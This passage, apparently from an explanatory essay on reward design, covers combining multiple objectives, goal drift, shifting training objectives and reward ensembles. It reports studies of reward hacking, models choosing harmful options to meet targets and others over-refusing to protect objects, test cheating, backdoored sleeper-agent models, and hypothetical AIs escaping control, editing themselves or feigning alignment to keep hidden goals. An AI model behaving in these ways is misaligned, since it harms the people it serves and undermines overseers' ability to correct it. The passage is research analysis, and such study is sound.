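How those totals affect training depends on the algorithm. Yuan and colleagues mainly used GRPO, in which the model writes eight responses to the same problem. The algorithm compares each response's total with the group's average, then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose seven responses are tidy but wrong, and the eighth is correct but too long and badly formatted. The seven earn 2 points each and the eighth earns 1, so the average is 1.875. Training then makes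 the only correct response less likely and the other seven slightly more likely.

The model improves on format and length first because it can earn those rewards on every problem, however hard. Once tidy wrong answers are common, many groups contain no correct answer. If all eight responses in a group are tidy and wrong, they all earn 2, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. It can stay stuck this way even though better responses exist.

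Other algorithms reduced accuracy much less. The untrained model averaged 55.9% accuracy across three sets of competition-style problems, and training with fixed equal weights under GRPO reduced this to 37.5%. With the same rewards and weights, accuracy was 54.3% under PPO, an older method that uses a second model to estimate how well a response should score, and 52.5% under GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before combining them. But GRPO with fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a much weaker model at the start, from 8.5% to 15.9%. Most of these results come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little, but an 18-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

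### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights as training goes on. Their method gives a reward more weight if it meets any of three conditions, and the effects multiply:

- its average is below the average of all the rewards;
- its scores vary a lot relative to their average;
- it has stopped improving or is getting worse.

The method then rescales the weights to average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.25 while format and length each average 0.95. With the settings used in the maths experiment, the first condition alone gives accuracy a weight of about 2.45 and the others about 0.27 each. A correct but untidy response now scores 2.45 and a tidy but wrong one scores 0.55, which reverses their order.

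The table compares this method with two simpler rules from earlier work, using GRPO throughout. All scores are out of 100.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 25.6 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 37.5 |
| More weight to low-scoring rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 43.5 |
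| More weight to fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| Adaptive weights (Yuan and colleagues) | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

Whether adaptive weighting produced a better balance depends on the measure used. It did best on accuracy and on the lowest of the three scores, but scored lower than fixed weights on format, length and the average of the three, which training with fixed equal weights is designed to raise. Almost anyone would prefer the adaptive result because a neatly formatted wrong answer is worthless, but equal weights don't account for that.

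The adaptive rule doesn't contain that information either. It favoured accuracy because accuracy was lagging. If the designers had also rewarded rhyming answers, the rule might have put much of its weight on rhyming, since that reward would also be hard to earn. Designers can build a lasting preference for one reward into the rule, but doing so made no clear difference in this experiment. Accuracy was 60.2% with a preference for accuracy and 60.7% without.

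Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward, and keeping the weights fixed, brought accuracy to only 45.9%. At those weights, a correct answer with no other merits and a tidy wrong answer each earn 1.5 points.

The improvement over the untrained model is also less certain than the improvement over fixed weights. When Yuan and colleagues tried other settings of their rule, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%. Every setting easily beat the 37.5% from fixed weights, but the worst was slightly below the 55.9% the model scored before training.

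The same pattern appeared when they trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. On 200 questions that needed long explanations, fixed weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised both, citations to 77.0 and correctness to 65.3. In one failure, the documents contained the right answer, a man named Rob Davies, but the model never mentioned him. It wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and cited the right document.

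A third experiment rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence in open-ended conversation. These three tend to rise together, and fixed weights raised each by about 18 to 23 points in Qwen3-4B. Adaptive weights added less than one more point to each, so fixed weights do little harm when the goals are mostly compatible. The same reward model scored the responses in training and in evaluation, so this experiment could not have revealed proxy failure. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct a faulty reward. None of the three experiments tests unlimited pursuit, because the rewards all had ceilings and the models had no resources to acquire.

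### Making the other rewards depend on the main one

A designer who knows which reward matters most can make the others depend on it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of small-budget training, the engineer Luv Verma (2026) describes doing this with a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. The agent's reward had five components, and adding them up led to reward hacking and a collapse. Verma fixed this with a *correctness gate*, which limits how much the other components count when the answer is wrong.

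The simplest gate is multiplication. In the maths experiment, designers could have used accuracy × (1 + format + length). A tidy wrong answer would earn nothing, a correct but untidy one would earn 1, and a perfect one would earn 3. But eight wrong answers would all score zero however they were written, so the model would learn nothing from problems it can't yet solve. Verma had a similar problem when rewards stayed at zero early in training, and recommends partial credit.

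The search agent is also evidence for using several rewards. Verma reports that training collapsed in one case when the only reward was F1, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, but survived with the multi-part reward. Without rewards for its behaviour, the agent also called its tools excessively. The extra rewards therefore prevented one kind of bad behaviour, but simply adding them together made another kind possible.

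These results come from one engineer using one or a few graphics processors. Verma warns that such evidence is limited and describes one comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

### Limits on each reward

A mixture of rewards can also go wrong because its parts are unreliable. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied *composite* reward models, which combine simpler models of different aspects of good writing. Each simpler model is a useful guide up to a point, but optimizing for it beyond that point makes the writing worse. This is proxy failure, and it can happen with any of the combined models.

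Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the component rewards significantly affects the scores at which responses stop improving. Suppose one reward measures detail and another measures politeness, and longer responses score higher on both. A designer who trains on detail alone might find that responses improve until the detail score reaches 0.8. Adding the politeness reward also pushes the model to write more, so responses may become padded before the detail score reaches 0.8. The limits the designer found by testing each reward separately would then be wrong for the combination.

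Their solution replaces fixed weights with constraints that keep each reward within the range where it is still a useful guide. Training enforces these constraints by adjusting the weights, known as *Lagrange multipliers*. Roughly, a reward's weight grows while the reward is below its limit and shrinks as the reward reaches it. The method performed better in the researchers' evaluation. It resembles the homeostatic agent with targets of 10 and 10, except that the targets mark where the measurements stop being trustworthy rather than how much of each thing anybody wants. Moskovitz and colleagues change weights to stop the model from pursuing a reward too far, while Yuan and colleagues change them to make the model pursue a reward it is neglecting.

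The limits are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a test of a version of the method with a single reward model. To find the limit, the researchers trained models to push the reward as high as possible and compared the results with the scores of a "gold" model, which stood in for true quality. They repeated this several times and chose the most cautious limit. This requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which designers may lack, as Neth objected in the household case. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to search for the limits during a single training run.

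### Balancing goals from instructions

Once developers deploy a model, users give it goals in words, and usually no formula tells it how to combine them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested how well models balance such goals over time. Their subjects were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which played four simple games in text:

- **Sustainability.** Harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left.
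- **One target.** Keep a level close to its target while random changes push it up and down.
- **Two targets.** Do the same with two independent levels.
- **Diminishing returns.** Divide up to ten units per step between two totals. The rewards are logarithmic, and there is a penalty for letting the totals drift apart.

Each game lasted 100 steps, and the researchers ran 10 trials per model. At every step the model received the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. The game reported the reward for each goal separately and never gave a total.

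Both models usually managed one target, but with two they sometimes let one level rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for the first few steps. By step 31 one level was about 300 too high, and the model then added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units to it in successive steps. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished only 3 above. Adding 325 units earned 325 points for consumption, but the penalty for overshooting was more than 100,000.

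Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a different way in the game with diminishing returns. The totals began at 110 and 120, and after seven steps the model had brought them to 149 and 151. It then gave more and more to the first total, and from step 11 it put all ten units there on nearly every step. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The model earned about 254 points from harvesting, while an even split of the same units would have earned about 337. The imbalance penalty was far larger. By the last step, the model was earning about 1 point for its harvest and losing 460 to the penalty.

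The scores did not encourage the runaway level in the first game, which looks like unlimited pursuit, or the lopsided totals in the second, which look like imbalance. The first game penalised overshooting and the second rewarded sharing. The measurements were also accurate, so this wasn't proxy failure. A good combination rule determines what a maximiser would do, but these models weren't maximising the rewards they were given.

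### Maximising or repeating

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser. They suggest that uncertain models may fall back on maximising one thing, perhaps because developers train them on weighted sums of rewards, which can favour concentrating on a single goal. They suggest another possible cause is *self-imitation*, in which a model continues the pattern of its recent actions instead of responding to the situation.

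The recorded actions fit self-imitation better. The game with two targets set no limit on how much the model could add. A model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini went up by fives, as if continuing a number sequence. In a trial of the diminishing-returns game, the same model divided its units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10. The sequence could go no further, and the model was still answering 0 and 10 at the end of the game.

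Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake in that game started as a sensible correction. The first total was behind, so the model gave it 5 units, then 6, 7 and 8. This brought the totals almost level, but the model continued to 9 and 10.

The models' behaviour in the sustainability game is harder to explain as maximising. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth. But GPT-4o mini let the resource grow to its maximum of 20 and then, late in the game, took 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle. A greedy agent would have taken more, since the game's regrowth formula allowed a harvest of 5 units at every step without reducing the stock.

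Self-imitation may also explain why the runaway sequences rose. A model can't add less than zero, so a sequence that drifts away from small numbers has much more room to rise than to fall. But self-imitation doesn't explain why the models did well with one target, where the same kind of pattern could have developed. A later abstract of *BioBlue* proposes that recent actions come to influence the models more than the original instructions do, and calls the difference between one goal and two an open question. Part of the reason may be that small models find two numbers harder to track than one.

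*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal to stick to in a simulated stock market. Every agent drifted from its goal to some extent when it met a competing objective or had spent a long time on an intermediate goal. The agents drifted more by failing to act, such as by not selling stocks that no longer fitted the goal, than by making new decisions against it. Further tests suggest that pattern-matching plays an important role in this drift.

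Researchers could largely separate the two explanations for the runaway behaviour in BioBlue by hiding the model's past actions. The model could still choose well from the current state and the rules. If the behaviour disappears, repetition is probably the main cause, and if it continues, a bias towards maximising becomes more plausible.

It's also unclear how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples instead of overall success rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta mention in an earlier post on the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some trials went well until the end. They argue that averages would be misleading, because failures start at different times and a trial that favours one goal cancels out a trial that favours the other. That is a good reason to look at individual trials, but they could still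 have counted how many failed. Both models are also small and date from 2024, so the results show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often a current model would fail.

### Single choices by larger models

Larger models can also favour one goal heavily, even in a single decision with no history to imitate. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) asked models to act as managers with a target to meet, such as a higher crop yield. Each scenario offered one option that met the target but harmed some people, for example by causing minor injuries, and a safe option that performed worse. In a control set, the option that met the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it.

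| Model | Chose the safe option when people were at risk | Chose the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

Models can give their target too much weight or too little. Qwen-3-8B nearly always put its target ahead of protecting people, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave up its target to protect furniture. The models don't seem to choose this way out of ignorance, because their judgments matched people's when the researchers asked them directly which options were harmful.

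The more cautious models behaved as if avoiding harm had almost absolute priority. Raising the benefit of the harmful option from 10% to 50% had little effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but every model became more careful when the harm would affect 15% of people instead of 5%. An agent that weighed the two goals against each other would have responded to the larger benefit as well as the larger harm.

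In some respects, the test exaggerates how one-sided the models are. It allowed only two answers per scenario, whereas a real manager could look for a compromise, and it counted a refusal as a failure. The scenarios also included pressures on the models, such as competitors already using the harmful method.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Simhi and colleagues added a prompt stressing how important the target was, some models' rates of avoiding harm fell by ten percentage points or more. In BioBlue, a hint about the need for balance made the models divide their units more evenly between goals, though some trials still ended with all the units going to one goal.

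## Objectives that change during training

Developers can also give a model its objectives one at a time instead of combining them in a formula. For example, an agent might play thousands of short episodes, each long enough to pick up ten items in any mix of coins and gems. In 60% of episodes, each coin earns one point and gems earn nothing. In the other 40%, each gem earns one point and coins earn nothing. What the agent learns depends on whether it can tell the two kinds of episode apart and on their order.

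If the room always looks the same and the points arrive only at the end, the agent can't tell whether coins or gems count in a given episode. Random switching then has the same effect as a fixed weighted sum, because of *linearity of expectation*. A 60% chance of one reward and a 40% chance of another are worth, on average, 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, whatever the two rewards are. Picking up c coins and g gems therefore earns 0.6c + 0.4g points on average, the same weighted sum that led an earlier agent to turn all its material into good A. Ten coins average 6 points, five of each average 5, and ten gems average 4, so the best policy is to take ten coins every time. If each episode instead rewarded the logarithm of the count, the agent would take six coins and four gems, just as it would under a fixed sum of logarithms with the same weights.

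If the room has a lamp that glows red when coins earn points and blue when gems do, an agent that follows the lamp earns 10 points in every episode. No fixed mixture averages more than 6, so training favours a conditional policy. Without a lamp, an agent that saw each point as it earned it could pick up one coin and switch to gems if the coin earned nothing, which would average 9.6 points.

In the last version there is no lamp, and the episodes come in blocks. After each episode the agent learns what both kinds of item were worth, and moves its estimate of each 1% of the way towards that value. In the next episode it collects whichever kind it rates higher. With blocks of six coin episodes and four gem episodes, its estimate for coins settles near 0.6 and it always takes coins. With blocks of 600 and 400, it switches to gems about 70 episodes into each gem block. If training ends with a gem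 block of that length, the finished agent collects gems, even though coins were rewarded in most of its training episodes.

### Three outcomes of shifting training

Developers of language models switch objectives in this way. After a model's initial training on text, they alternate between reinforcement learning with various rewards and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples. They do this partly to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

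*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026) asks what kind of agent this produces. People often assume that the model ends up maximising a weighted sum of its training objectives, or that only the latest objective matters. Each assumption fits one version of the coins and gems, but the essay argues that neither holds in general. It proposes that the outcome depends mainly on two factors:

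- **How distinguishable the regimes are.** A regime is a kind of training with its own data and objective. The less computation a model needs to tell which one it is in, the more easily it can behave differently in each.
- **How much structure they share.** Skills from one regime may help in another or get in the way. Frequent switching adds to the pressure to share, because separate machinery for each regime takes time to build.

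| | Regimes easy to tell apart | Regimes hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Much shared structure** | Generalist | Generalist |
| **Little shared structure** | Conditional policy | Repeated overwriting |

A *generalist* has one way of behaving that works everywhere. If the coins and gems lay in the same locked chests, for instance, the agent could learn to open chests and do well in every episode. OpenAI's InstructGPT may be a real case. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that its developers trained it to follow instructions in English and it also followed them in French, which suggests that it learned something about obedience in general. Overwriting, which the essay calls "strategy churn", happened to the agent with long blocks and no lamp.

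The essay suggests that switching might prevent some kinds of fanaticism, because behaviour that fits one regime too closely does badly when the regime changes. Quick switches may therefore weed out narrow optimisers before they have fully developed. The essay also argues that an optimiser of the weighted sum will lose out, because a specialist beats it within each regime. But this does not hold in a room without a lamp and with random switching, where the specialist in gems averages only 4 points and the weighted-sum optimiser is the best agent.

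The scheme is a best guess with no experiments to support it, and commenters found gaps. One asked why a model would learn to choose between two specialised behaviours. If it trains only on coins and then only on gems, it never has to choose, because the current behaviour is always the right one. To learn to choose, it needs some overlap between the stages or repeated switches between them. Another commenter proposed the length of each stage as a third factor, since longer stages make overwriting more likely. The essay treats length as part of the pressure to share structure, but it may be better treated separately, because lengthening the blocks of coins and gems from 6 and 4 to 600 and 400 changed the agent's behaviour while the items and clues stayed the same.

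Designers may be able to choose how a model resolves a conflict between objectives. Suppose a model is trained to be honest and helpful, and also trained on coding tasks whose tests it can cheat. The two conflict, so it may develop a separate cheating personality for coding. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the coding tasks to write code that passes only the given tests. Cheating is then a way of doing what the user wants, and the essay suggests that the model can keep a single helpful character.

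### An experiment with changing tasks

Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Task Diversity*, studied a much simpler kind of training that changes over time, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To make an example, a program drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by the matching hidden number, then added the results and some noise to get the answer. The transformer was given a series of examples from one task and had to predict each answer from the examples before it.

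A transformer can do this in two ways. It can memorise the tasks in its training set and identify which one it has been given, which is the best method if no other tasks come up. Or it can learn something close to *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that also works on new tasks because it estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone. Raventós and colleagues had already shown that, with a fixed training set, transformers memorise when there are few tasks and learn the general method when there are many.

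Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the set of tasks during training. In some runs, every task drifted a little at each training step. In others, new tasks replaced old ones at random times, so that each place in the set held 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks over the run. The sets contained between 2 and 4,096 tasks at any one time. Each run lasted 524,000 steps, and they ran each setting with seven random seeds.

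The transformer needed fewer tasks to learn the general method when the tasks changed faster. When there were few tasks and they changed slowly, it memorised the current set and kept updating its memory for hundreds of thousands of steps. The table shows more detailed runs with 32 tasks, one run per setting. The middle column shows roughly how long it took for a task to mostly change, calculated from the drift formula or the number of replacements.

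| How the 32 tasks changed | Steps a task lasted | What the transformer did |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | All 524,000 | Memorised them |
| Drift, step size 0.0001 | 20,000 | Kept memorising the latest versions |
| Drift, step size 0.001 | 2,000 | Moved towards the general method |
| Drift, step size 0.1 | 20 | Treated tasks as draws from the long-run average |
| 10 tasks in each place | 52,000 | Kept memorising the latest set |
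| 100 tasks in each place | 5,200 | Moved towards the general method |

Drift and replacement gave similar results. In both, the transformer seems to have stopped memorising once a task lasted only thousands of steps. The same pattern appeared with the coins and gems, where short blocks led the agent to the best policy on average and long blocks led it to follow the latest reward.

The cause is less clear. The total number of tasks seen during training can't explain it alone, because many of the transformers saw enough tasks to have generalised if the set had been fixed, and still memorised. The number of tasks seen in some recent period may matter instead. Or training may favour stable solutions, since it keeps reinforcing whatever stays useful, while a memorised task has to be learned again each time it changes. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They suggest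 cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorising unstable without adding new tasks.

Fast change didn't always produce a generalist, either. With two tasks and a drift of 0.01, none of the seven runs settled on a solution.

The experiment supports two of the three proposed outcomes, overwriting and the generalist, and doesn't test for conditional policies that span different stages of training. It also provides little evidence about goals, because the transformers predicted numbers and took no actions. Their training data changed, but their objective, accurate prediction, stayed the same. A model that learns a general method for regression has become more competent, but not necessarily more moderate.

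### The case against a single fixed goal

Yudkowsky told his critics that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would behave like one with a single goal. He took "monomaniacal" to mean wanting only one thing, but it can also mean wanting the same things in every situation. An agent that wants coins when the lamp is red and gems when it is blue isn't monomaniacal in the second sense, and it is harder to argue about what such an agent will do in the long run.

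The blogger nostalgebraist argued this point further in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). According to the essay, people writing about the dangers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) usually assume it has a particular structure. The AI has many abilities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and each involves pursuing a smaller goal very effectively. A "wrapper" around these abilities has one final goal and decides when to use each of them. Nothing inside the wrapper can ever change that goal.

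People show that an agent can reason across many areas without having one permanent goal that directs everything it does. A person can see that a good chess move might win a tournament, that the prize money could pay for a rental car, and that they could drive the car to the shop for milk. People's goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. They also became far more capable than other apes without acquiring such a permanent goal. An agent that already has a fixed goal has a reason to protect it, but that doesn't explain how the agent came to have one.

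According to Nostalgebraist, an AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are, but humanity could still lose its place as the dominant species. Nostalgebraist considers that outcome bad, but much less bad than the catastrophe that a misaligned wrapper would be certain to cause.

Shard theory is an account of how an agent could end up with goals of this looser kind. It defines shards as computations in a brain or an artificial network that steer behaviour in particular contexts. When a shard leads to reward, learning strengthens it and makes it more likely to switch on in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as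 deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time these become a lasting influence on decisions about friends that is inactive in other situations. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent utility function or have a mishmash of desires like these.

The same view has a more formal version, in which an agent's utility function takes two inputs, the outcome and the context. Its supporters argue that fixed goals are rare among the possibilities. Suppose the lamp has ten colours and the agent may prefer either coins or gems under each. There are 1,024 possible patterns, and the agent wants the same thing under every colour in only two of them. But this proves little unless training is equally likely to produce every pattern. If it were, an agent that had learned to take coins under nine colours would have only an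 even chance of taking coins under the tenth. Networks usually do much better than that because training tends to produce simple patterns, and "always coins" is a very simple one.

A better argument is that we can't tell what an agent wants from the rewards it earns. Suppose the best route to a reward runs through places A, B, C and D. One agent wants to reach D from the start and plans the whole route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both take the same steps and earn the same rewards, so training on this route doesn't favor the planner. In an unfamiliar place, the planner may still head for D, while the other agent could do almost anything.

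This shows that an agent can succeed without a fixed goal, at least on tasks it has practised. It is less convincing for long and varied tasks. If someone blocks the road between B and C, the planner looks for a detour, while the other agent must already have learned the right preference at every point along the detour. Ngo and colleagues expect training to make agents plan towards goals more over time, because planning lets an agent do well with limited data.

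Supporters of context-dependent goals also hope that an AI that set out to transform the world would stop trying partway, because each step would take it further from familiar situations. That might happen, but the AI could do permanent damage first. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent that kept learning while it acted and cut down every tree nearby before it learned to leave some to regrow.

### What stays useful when the objective changes

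Even if an agent's goals keep changing, money, tools and continued existence help with nearly all of them. Ngo and colleagues argue that training tends to instil whichever goals are most consistently associated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of them could reinforce resource-gathering throughout, even if it rewarded each task only occasionally. For example, if coins and gems both came in locked chests, keys would help in every episode, while training would reward coins in 60% of episodes and gems in 40%.

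Ngo and colleagues describe a small game in which Langosco and colleagues observed something close to this. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent still skilfully collected far more keys than it could use. This is evidence that an agent can come to pursue a means as an end. But it comes from one toy game with one unchanging reward, and the agent had never encountered a surplus of keys in training. Including a surplus in some training rounds, where collecting useless keys wasted time, might well have taught it to stop. How much an agent learns to gather probably depends on whether its training ever penalizes gathering too much.

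Changing the objective can even make general-purpose resources more attractive. Suppose the lamp comes on only after the agent's first move. If the agent heads straight for the coins, it will collect ten items if coins are rewarded, but only four if it has to turn back for gems. If it fetches a cart instead, it will have time to collect nine of either kind. An agent that knew coins would be rewarded would skip the cart. But with a 60% chance of coins and a 40% chance of gems, the agent does better by fetching the cart, which earns 9 points, than by heading for the coins, which earns 7.6 on average.

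A theorem by Turner and colleagues, which Ngo and colleagues cite, makes this more general. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and prove that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead to high-power situations. But training may not find the best policies. Ngo and colleagues also cite research by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, expressed a stronger wish to gain resources and to avoid changes to their goals. A stated wish is weaker evidence than an action, particularly from a model trained on a great deal of fiction about power-hungry machines.

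An agent can also do well under every objective by trying to score well on whichever one is in use. An agent that wants points will check the lamp, collect the right items, and adapt at once if developers add a third kind. Shifting objectives could therefore favour an agent that cares about the score itself. *What goals will AIs have?* (2025) gives the main argument for this, which is that an AI that wants anything else will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will correct it. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Training ends after a finite number of steps, conflicts between the score and other goals may be rare, and most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour.

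Changing the objective does not solve the problem of a hidden long-term goal either. Ngo and colleagues explain that a model that understood its own training could earn high rewards to keep its goals intact and win its developers' trust. It could do that under any series of objectives, so switching between them would produce no poorly rewarded behavior for training to correct.

The reply about shared means is the best supported of the replies to the case against fixed goals, but it leaves open whether an agent would pursue resources without limit. An agent that gathers resources in every context has a lasting habit, but that habit could be as limited as buying enough petrol for each trip. The pursuit is unlimited only if the agent keeps gathering when it already has enough for everything it might do.

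### Whether shifting goals would settle into one

An agent with conflicting goals may have a reason to end the conflict. Suppose the agent with the lamp cares about future episodes as well as the present one. While the lamp is red, the agent wants coins, and it can foresee that it will waste time on gems when the lamp is blue. If the agent breaks the lamp so that the light stays red, it will collect 10,000 coins over the next thousand episodes instead of about 6,000. People do something similar when they hand over their car keys before drinking.

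The agent might also reach a compromise between its objectives. If it spends two of its ten moves under each colour hiding the items it will want under the other, it collects only eight useful items an episode. If it stopped hiding items, it could collect ten, which is better by both objectives. This compromise would be stable, and the agent would still collect coins under red and gems under blue. So even if capable agents tend to resolve conflicts between their objectives, they may still pursue different things in different situations. A lasting compromise could also be a weighted sum of the objectives, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of weighted sums.

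This argument applies only to an agent that foresees its own changes of mind, can influence them, and has goals that reach beyond the current context. An agent that wants coins only while the lamp is red has no reason to touch the lamp. Developers who train agents on projects that last for weeks may be giving them longer-term goals, but nobody has shown that a trained model merges its conflicting goals into one. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's essay expects any pull towards a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the influence of training data and the goals people specify. The commenter adds that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people are strategic by nature. This objection is fair for existing systems, but people can't retrain their own brains, and an AI may be able to edit itself or train its successor.

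*Clippy, the friendly paperclipper* describes a hypothetical AI that a company trains to enjoy both making paperclips and helping people. The AI escapes, learns how to retrain the part of itself that evaluates plans, and considers deleting its interest in people. That would let it make slightly more paperclips, but the plan looks terrible to the part of it that likes helping.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI now scores 100 on paperclips and 100 on helping people, and that deleting its interest in people would change the scores to 101 and 0. If it always weights paperclips at 0.9 and people at 0.1, the deletion would lower its weighted total from 100 to 90.9, so it keeps the interest. It would go ahead only if people had a weight below about 1%. But if its interests depend on context and it makes the decision in the factory, where it thinks only about paperclips, it compares 100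 with 101 and permanently deletes its interest in people. The context-dependent agent is more dangerous in this case because a goal can affect the decision to delete it only if that goal is active when the decision is made.

One commenter objected that the story assumes an AI that already cares about people in the right way. Such an AI needs only a small push to keep caring, the commenter argued, but the hard part is instilling that concern in the first place, which nobody knows how to do.

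### Extremes within each context

The agent with the lamp switches between objectives, but it pursues each one to the extreme. Like the agent that tossed a coin to choose between goods A and B, it is balanced only on average, and every episode ends with ten of one item and none of the other. Switching also doesn't limit how much the agent tries to get. The harm it can do depends on what it can reach before the lamp changes. That is very little in a room with ten items, but an agent that runs a business for a year under one instruction has much more time and scope.

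*What goals will AIs have?* calls this arrangement an "if-else compromise", as opposed to a weighted compromise, in which the AI balances its goals all the time. The essay imagines an AI of about 2027 that can do the work of a research engineer. Such an AI might think of itself as honest and harmless but spend 95% of its time doing whatever earns reward, and follow its written principles only when they plainly forbid something. The essay compares it to a careerist who rarely thinks about humanity but would jump into a pond to save a drowning child. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who describe themselves as extremely uncertain, put the chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in such an AI's goals at 80%, 90% and 80% respectively. For weighted compromises they gave 40%, 90% and 80%.

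There is experimental evidence that conditional policies can exist and last. Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Ngo and colleagues describe, trained language models to behave well when the date suggested that training was still going on and badly when it suggested that the model was in use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a reward seeker that cheated when a grader was visible and otherwise behaved well. In both cases, though, the researchers set out to create a model that misbehaved. Behaviour can also spread from one context to others, as when mentions of goblins spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to its other answers, so the division between contexts may not be clean.

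Shard theory allows for a milder outcome, because several shards can be active at once. A desire to be honest might be active in the same situations as a desire to make money, and restrain it. Ngo and colleagues accept that good goals might restrain bad ones, but they doubt that the restraint would hold in a very capable agent. If the agent's idea of honesty differs even slightly from people's, and it can think of very many ways to make money, some will meet its standard of honesty but not theirs. This is another case of proxy failure, in a goal the agent has learned for itself. It is most likely when the agent searches hard for ways to make money, and an agent with many shards may not search as hard as a maximiser would.

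Conditional policies also make an AI harder to test. Suppose an agent takes coins under a red lamp and gems under a blue one. A tester who uses only red lamps will see no sign that it ever takes gems. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* warns that a model might be sincerely well behaved during an evaluation and change sharply in other situations, without being aware of it. Such a model would have no plan to deceive anyone, so a search for deceptive reasoning would find nothing. Testers would have to put the model in the situation that changes its behaviour, and they may not know which situation that is.

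## Ensembles of reward models

Neither adding objectives together nor switching between them corrects wrong scores. Ensembles are meant to address such errors by combining several estimates of one goal into a single reward.

When the estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and the answer may be exploiting a mistake. But an ensemble doesn't help with real trade-offs between goals. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, the scores for accuracy, format and length were already correct, so five copies of each would not have stopped the model from writing tidy wrong answers.

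Treating disagreement between reward models as error assumes that there is one right score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes that people who rate answers typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, reward models trained on different raters will disagree even when each perfectly predicts its own raters' preferences, and averaging their scores mixes two goals.

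Amodei and colleagues had two kinds of ensemble in mind when they proposed "multiple rewards" in 2016. Designers could build the same measure several times, for example with three cameras that all detect mess, or use different stand-ins for the same goal, such as a camera and a dust sensor. Three cameras protect against a faulty lens, but a sheet thrown over the mess would hide it from all three, though perhaps not from a dust sensor.

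Ensembles have since become the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). In the simplest version, developers train several copies of a model with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. They then use the variance of the copies' scores as a measure of uncertainty.

### Combining the estimates

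Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores R₁ to Rₖ into one reward:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k
- **Worst case:** the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ
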